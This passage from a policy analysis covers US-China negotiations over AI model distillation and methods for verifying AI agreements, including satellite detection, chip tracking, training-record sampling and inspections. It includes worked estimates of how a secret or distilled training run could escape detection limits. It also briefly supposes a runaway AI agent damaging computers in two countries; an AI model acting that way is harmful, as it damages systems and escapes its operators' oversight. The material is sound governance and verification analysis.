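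Washington has also suspended its "affiliates rule" of September 2025, which would extend Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. The trade truce expires the same day, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

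Beijing has repeatedly threatened to respond to US measures without specifying what it would do. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported that Beijing warned Washington in July over possible AI sanctions. In September the commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of countering distillation". After the November chip rule, it again promised countermeasures if Washington "insists on going its own way", as paraphrased in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

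In 2025, nine days after Washington published the affiliates rule, China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. Both governments suspended their measures that November. Listing DeepSeek or Alibaba over distillation would exactly meet the condition in the ministry's September threat, so American negotiators should expect a response on the scale of the rare earth controls, not just another statement.

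### Whether officials have discussed it

Neither government has publicly said that distillation came up in New York, Washington or Shenzhen, and the September texts do not mention it. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's CNBC interview after Shenzhen covers chips, trade and military AI, but not distillation. The subject may have come up in private, since the New York talks took place 12 days after the advisory, and they involved the commerce ministry, which had just rejected the accusations. But both sides had good reason to avoid it while trying to agree on an incident channel.

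China has since hinted that the dialogue could deal with such complaints. People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry, in its October protest against the DeepSeek ban and the sanctions, asked the United States to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism". A delegation that raised the fake accounts could fairly quote this, but it would then have to hear China's complaints about chips.

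### The negotiators' options

The simplest choice is to leave distillation out of the talks. The dialogue is new, the two sides have agreed on little of its content, and a quarrel about theft could use up a whole meeting. American companies can also do much to protect themselves. Zhou describes how Anthropic has limited customers' ability to edit conversation history, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reports that American developers and the US government are closing off methods that Chinese companies have long relied on.

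But distillation could still damage the talks if it were left off the agenda. Congress or the Commerce Department could penalise a Chinese developer at any time, and Beijing would probably retaliate while the two sides had nowhere to discuss it. Distillation would also come up as soon as the talks turned to testing closed models, because testers need the same kind of access as distillers.

A separate track for distillation would protect the incident channel from the argument. Officials who deal with trade, law enforcement and intellectual property could meet on their own schedule, and a bad meeting would not stop anyone from answering an emergency message. One precedent is from September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain, and set up regular talks between ministers.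 Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins at American companies for a while, but by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement.

The separation would be partly artificial, because Bessent and He Lifeng are responsible for both AI and trade. China would also expect to discuss the chip rules in any forum on commercial complaints. The American side would have to share more evidence than it has published, since Chinese officials would struggle to investigate accounts that nobody has identified to them.

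Some negotiators may be tempted to trade restraint on distillation for access to chips. Each side can give something the other wants, and a Chinese company with more computing power would have somewhat less need for answers from American models. More H200 licences would be a poor offer, since China is ordering few of the chips. Moonshot's forecast suggests that remote access is worth more. The timing is also convenient for the Treasury to adjust the rule, because comments close on 19 January and the licence deadline for existing data centres falls in February.

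The exchange would still be bad for Washington. A company could resume distillation under new names within a week, but Washington could not take back what a Chinese model had learned on the additional chips. Washington refused to trade chips for safety in 2024, and the defence bill may soon give Congress a say. The deal would also be awkward for Beijing, which would have to promise to stop something it denies has happened, in return for American technology it no longer wants to depend on.

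The last option is to agree on rules for access to models. Both governments could tell their companies not to use false identities, and not to return under another name after a provider has banned them. These rules would apply equally to an American company that wanted to distil a closed Chinese model. Neither side would have to decide whether distillation is theft. Both countries' laws already treat fraud as an unfair way to compete. Each government could name a contact to receive complaints that include the account details.

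Such rules have drawbacks too. Anthropic would have to reveal some of how it detects distillers, and the Chinese government would have to police its most successful AI companies on behalf of their American competitors. Chinese officials would also ask what their companies may do under their own names. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a rule against false names would in practice bar Chinese companies from using Claude at all. A paid licence for limited distillation, excluding abilities such as hacking, would give honest buyers an alternative. But American companies may not want to sell such a licence, and the US government may not let them.

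The best course is probably to discuss rules against false identities on a separate track and to keep chips out of the deal. This would require American officials to stop asking Beijing to admit to theft, and Chinese officials to stop treating every complaint about fake accounts as hegemony. The track should start before Washington imposes any new penalty for distillation, because otherwise the first meeting will be about the penalty. The two sides have little time, because a defence bill is close to its final votes and a trade truce runs out on 10 January.

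## How to write a commitment that can be verified

A promise to stop companies from using false identities is worth little if neither government can verify that the other is keeping it. Verification depends on satellites, chips and inspectors, but also on how negotiators word the promise. No technology could check a promise to "develop advanced AI responsibly", but a promise to declare every large data centre is much easier to check because large data centres are visible from space.

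### From a principle to a promise

The drafters have five decisions to make:

1. Choose what the two sides will limit or declare. It should be something people can count, such as chips, megawatts, messages or days.
2. Find a trace that it leaves, preferably one that the other side cannot easily erase.
3. Choose who looks for the trace: the other government, an international body, a private auditor or the company itself.
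4. Define a breach, including how large or how late it has to be.
5. Agree on what follows, starting with something mild.

Here are two examples, with invented time limits:

| Decision | Testing the incident channel | Declaring large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| What the sides declare | One test message a week from each capital | Every site with more than 10 megawatts (MW) of AI computers |
| Trace | The message | Cooling equipment, power lines, chip deliveries |
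| Who looks | The duty officer in the other capital | Each government's satellite analysts |
| Breach | No message for eight days | A site still missing from the list 90 days after it opens |
| What follows | A call to a named official, then talks between ministers | A written question, then a visit, then suspension of the other side's declarations |

Self-reporting by companies or governments is the cheapest option, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that it does not replace outside oversight. The agreement should also count a refusal to cooperate, such as denying access, as a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a cheating government may never let anyone see the violation itself.

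No court can punish the United States or China for breaking such a commitment. The usual penalty is that the other side stops keeping its half, which works only if that half was valuable to the country that broke the commitment. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries can do without trust if they agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The September texts contain no shared warning signs or enforceable brakes.

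### Why governments refuse inspections

Governments sometimes turn inspectors away even when they aren't cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who confirms that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. A workable deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

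In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. In each period, arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat as long as:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, which the state loses if its cheating is detected. G is how much better off the state is with the new weapon than if it is caught and punished. With invented values of G = 30, S = 10 and k = 0.2, the watching state has to detect at least 20% of failed attempts if secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, and about 48% if the chance is 20%. The faster a country can cheat, the more closely the other has to watch. This matters for AI because developers can train a new model in months.

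To be monitored more closely, a state usually has to admit more inspectors. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the state can safely allow, no deal is possible. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow its government. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. They never agreed on similar limits for armies or air forces.

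Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be mild when the restricted item is large, slow to produce, unlike civilian goods and far from other secrets. A large data centre meets only the first two conditions. A data centre that trains a hacking model looks the same from outside as one that runs a shopping service. A data centre may also contain a model's parameters, which can be worth billions of dollars and fit on a single hard drive.

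The trade-off probably differs between the two countries. China publishes less about its economy and government, so foreign inspectors could learn more from a visit there. American companies are ahead in AI, so they have more technical secrets to lose. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspections will be easier to accept later. Either government could do this without waiting for the other.

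### The methods and how ready they are

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. Some work without the other country's permission, while others require access to its sites or rules about its hardware. No single method is enough for an ambitious agreement.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
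|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| Chip counts | How much computing power a country has | Partly in use | Smuggling and secret production |
| Location checks | Whether a chip is near where its owner says | Possible within about a year | Chips in storage |
| Sampling of training records | Whether a declared run is genuine | Small pilots | Undeclared computers |
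| Security features on chips | What code a chip has run | Some features on sale | Neither country trusts the other's chips |
| Inspectors | What is happening at a known site | Ready, if a country admits them | Staged visits |
| Whistleblowers | Projects that outsiders do not know about | Ready | Loyalty and fear |

**Satellites and power.** Analysts usually identify a data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, based on a single test in which software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A 10 MW site holds roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Intelligence agencies may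 be able to detect smaller sites. Power records can also help if the electricity company shares them.

**Chip counts.** Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. New chips are easier to track because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. China would still have to open the records of its own chip factories.

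A full Chinese declaration would also have to include chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Beijing is unlikely to hand Washington a list of Chinese companies' offences. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would help, but Congress might well object.

**Location checks.** A trusted server sends a message to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates the method as highly effective and not intrusive, though it is not yet used for export controls. China would be suspicious of it. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the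 Chinese market.

**Sampling of training records.** Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes the basic method:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's parameters.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector retrieves some snapshots and asks the developer to show where they belong in the record.
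4. The inspector checks part of the record, for example by repeating a short stretch of the training and comparing the result.

A snapshot that does not belong to any declared run is evidence of an undeclared one. Inspectors do not have to check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and they check *k* records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

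Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1% of records were falsely reported, 3,200 checks would reveal it with 96% confidence, regardless of how many records there are.

They also propose a way to verify the records. A device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would compute hashes of all passing data, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The other country would receive only the hashes, but it could later choose some of them and have the operator send the underlying data to a secure facility for testing. The device would not prevent a secret training run, but it would make the results hard to send out through the cables. Somebody would still have to watch the building in case the results were carried out.

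*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, describes two early projects. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, is preparing to check computations by repeating them on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing is testing several methods on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects are far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

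**Security features on chips.** Some leading chips can already prove which code they ran without revealing the data. Harack and colleagues doubt that new features of this kind will arrive soon. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei would probably have to take part, and the new chips would take years to replace the old ones. Nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Separate devices on the network are a better choice for two countries that distrust each other, because they could use older, simpler chips that both countries can inspect, and might take only months to build.

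Both approaches need a place to run the tests. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the two countries would build and guard together. It would run the tests on private data and release only the results.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that giving inspectors access to a site can often substitute for verification technology that is not ready. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for methods to borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

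Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers. Inspectors should therefore read the labels and also check that the machines work.

**Whistleblowers.** A whistleblower programme needs no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes ready for use, but cannot say how well they would work. An engineer who told a foreign government about a secret AI project would risk prosecution in either country. The agreement would have to make such reports legal and give the engineer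 somewhere safe to go.

### A training run that is hard to hide

Suppose the two countries ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP and one of them secretly attempts a run of 10^27. Each of its chips can perform 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

- Work per chip: 0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP
- Chips needed: 10^27 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 290,000
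- Power at 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip: 290,000 × 1.4 ≈ 400,000 kW, or 400 MW

That is about as much electricity as 340,000 American homes use. Koopmanschap and Barten assume only about 1 kW per chip, which would reduce the total to 290 MW. Even then, the site would draw 29 times as much power as the smallest site that analysts can reliably find. The run would also need about a quarter as many chips as Epoch AI attributes to China but not to a named owner.

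The cheating country could spread the chips over 41 sites, each using just under 10 MW. This could work if, as Harack and colleagues assume, developers will be able to train across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. But the country would still have to buy 290,000 chips, connect the sites and keep all the workers quiet. It could instead train over three years with about 26,000 chips and 37 MW, but the model would probably be obsolete before it was finished.

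Satellites, chip records and informants would therefore give a good chance of discovering such a run, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out well-disguised sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

### A distilled model that escapes the limit

Distilling someone else's model takes far less computing power. A common estimate for the computation in a training run is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 32 billion distilled tokens:

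- Computation: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^9) ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP
- Speed of 64 chips: 64 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second
- Time: about 240,000 seconds, or 2.8 days
- Power: 64 × 1.4 ≈ 90 kW

Millions of ordinary commercial buildings use about that much electricity. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would not affect the computation, which is roughly 160,000 times smaller than the secret run of 10^27 FLOP.

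Lowering the limit would not help much. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, and would monitor training above 10^22 FLOP. The distilled model's training falls below all of these limits. The draft would also monitor groups of more than 16 H100s, which would cover a 64-chip cluster, but a company could do the same work on 16 chips in 11 days.

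The calculation leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the base model. Pretraining a model with 32 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or more than three years on the same 64 chips. A company can skip that step by downloading an open-weight model, so a limit on new pretraining would do little to restrict the use of base models that are already available.

The distillation run would also be hard to find inside a declared data centre. At a site with 100,000 of the same chips, it would make up less than 0.002% of 100 days' work. Inspectors sampling the work at random would need about 170,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

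Distillation is easier to detect in the logs of the company whose model is being queried than through the computing power it uses. Governments that want to restrict it therefore have more to gain from rules against false accounts than from a limit on computing power.

### What the two countries could promise

Harack and colleagues rate how well countries could verify several types of agreement, both now and after five years of serious effort. Countries can already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, if the country sharing it can accept the risk of misuse. Rules on what data centres compute can't be verified yet, but could be after five years of that effort. Detailed rules for AI weapons are difficult to verify now and would still be difficult then.

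This ranking applies the same test to promises that the United States and China might make, from the easiest to check to the hardest:

| | Commitment | How the other side would check | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff the incident channel and test it weekly | It receives the test messages | Yes |
| 2 | Run the same safety test on the same open-weight model | It repeats the test | Yes |
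| 3 | Declare data centres above 10 MW | It compares the list with satellite images | Mostly |
| 4 | Report AI incidents that reach the other country | It looks for damage on its own computers | Partly |
| 5 | Act on complaints about false accounts | The AI provider sees whether the traffic stops | Partly |
| 6 | Test every frontier model before release | It examines test records and open-weight models | Partly, but not for closed models |
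| 7 | Report AI incidents that stay at home | It relies on leaks and whistleblowers | Hardly |
| 8 | Limit the size of training runs | It combines chip counts, inspections and training records | Not reliably, but perhaps within a few years |
| 9 | Limit distillation by computing power | It would have to monitor very small groups of chips | No |
| 10 | Limit AI research, including AI that improves itself | It would have to see code, experiments and staff | No |

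Incident reports appear twice because a government can see the reports it receives but not those the other side withholds. If a runaway agent damages computers in both countries, the victims can check the report against their own records. But if the agent never leaves the laboratory, the other government may learn of the incident only from someone who works there.

A limit on training runs would also need an early review date. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier development. In the model, cooperation can continue while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier faster and faster, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, the deal holds until month 18.9. The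 exact figure depends on Gan's assumptions, but it suggests governments should review a training limit at least once a year and whenever chip stocks grow quickly.

### Why self-improving AI is at the bottom

A country that wanted to stop AI from improving itself would have to restrict research, which leaves few physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small.

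Some research is easier to detect. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so developers need more computing power to confirm them. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview some of them or work permanently inside their companies, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. If AI systems take over most of the research, inspectors will have fewer people to interview. But companies could record everything the systems do, which would raise fewer privacy objections than monitoring employees.

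Governments could start with a narrower promise. Amodo gives the example of a company proving that the model it uses for its own AI research is a specific model that has passed certain tests. The other country would at least know that the system doing the work had undergone some checks, though this would not stop AI from improving itself. Outsiders cannot yet verify even this narrower promise at a large data centre.

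### Arguments against relying on verification

Many American sceptics doubt that China would keep a serious promise. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause its own. Chinese officials have the same problem with American promises, since a new president can drop a predecessor's agreement.

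The technology also makes cheating attractive. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how hard it is to control technology with both civilian and military uses. States want to restrict the military uses without giving up the civilian ones, but the same AI chips serve both. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model will also need fewer chips, so a limit that covers every important training run in 2027 may miss many in 2029.

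If Washington found a hidden Chinese data centre, it would have to decide how to respond. It already restricts sales of advanced chips to China and, since November, to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so it has fewer penalties left to threaten. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what response to a violation would deter cheating, or how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

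Supporters of verification reply that it does not have to be perfect. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, on a 1987 nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union: "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". The treaty needed to make cheating too risky to be worth attempting. A training limit could work the same way if each country expected the other to discover a large secret run before it produced a useful model.

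New methods may also ease the trade-off with security. An article in Lawfare describes techniques like OpenMined's, which keep the tested data private, as a possible solution. The idea also has support in Beijing, where Dong of Tsinghua University makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. But these techniques can only check the data that someone gives them, so they cannot find a computer that a government has kept secret.

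*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent for limits on frontier AI. The treaty is encouraging because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their nuclear forces. But missiles and bombers are much easier to count than AI models, and they have few civilian uses.

Both governments can already check a good deal of what they might promise about the incident channel, tests of open-weight models and large data centres. Neither country would gain anything by refusing to make those promises because others are impossible to verify. The sceptics are right that no one can reliably monitor distillation or small research projects across a border, and that a limit on large training runs would be premature in 2026.

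The two countries could also develop better verification methods together before they need them. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the bilateral AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, likewise calls for work on methods that both countries can trust.

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, their countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit such explosions. The United States and China could try something similar for AI. Each could bring a rack of ordinary chips to a neutral site and try to hide a small training run from the other's instruments. Neither would have to reveal a frontier model, and both would learn which methods fail.
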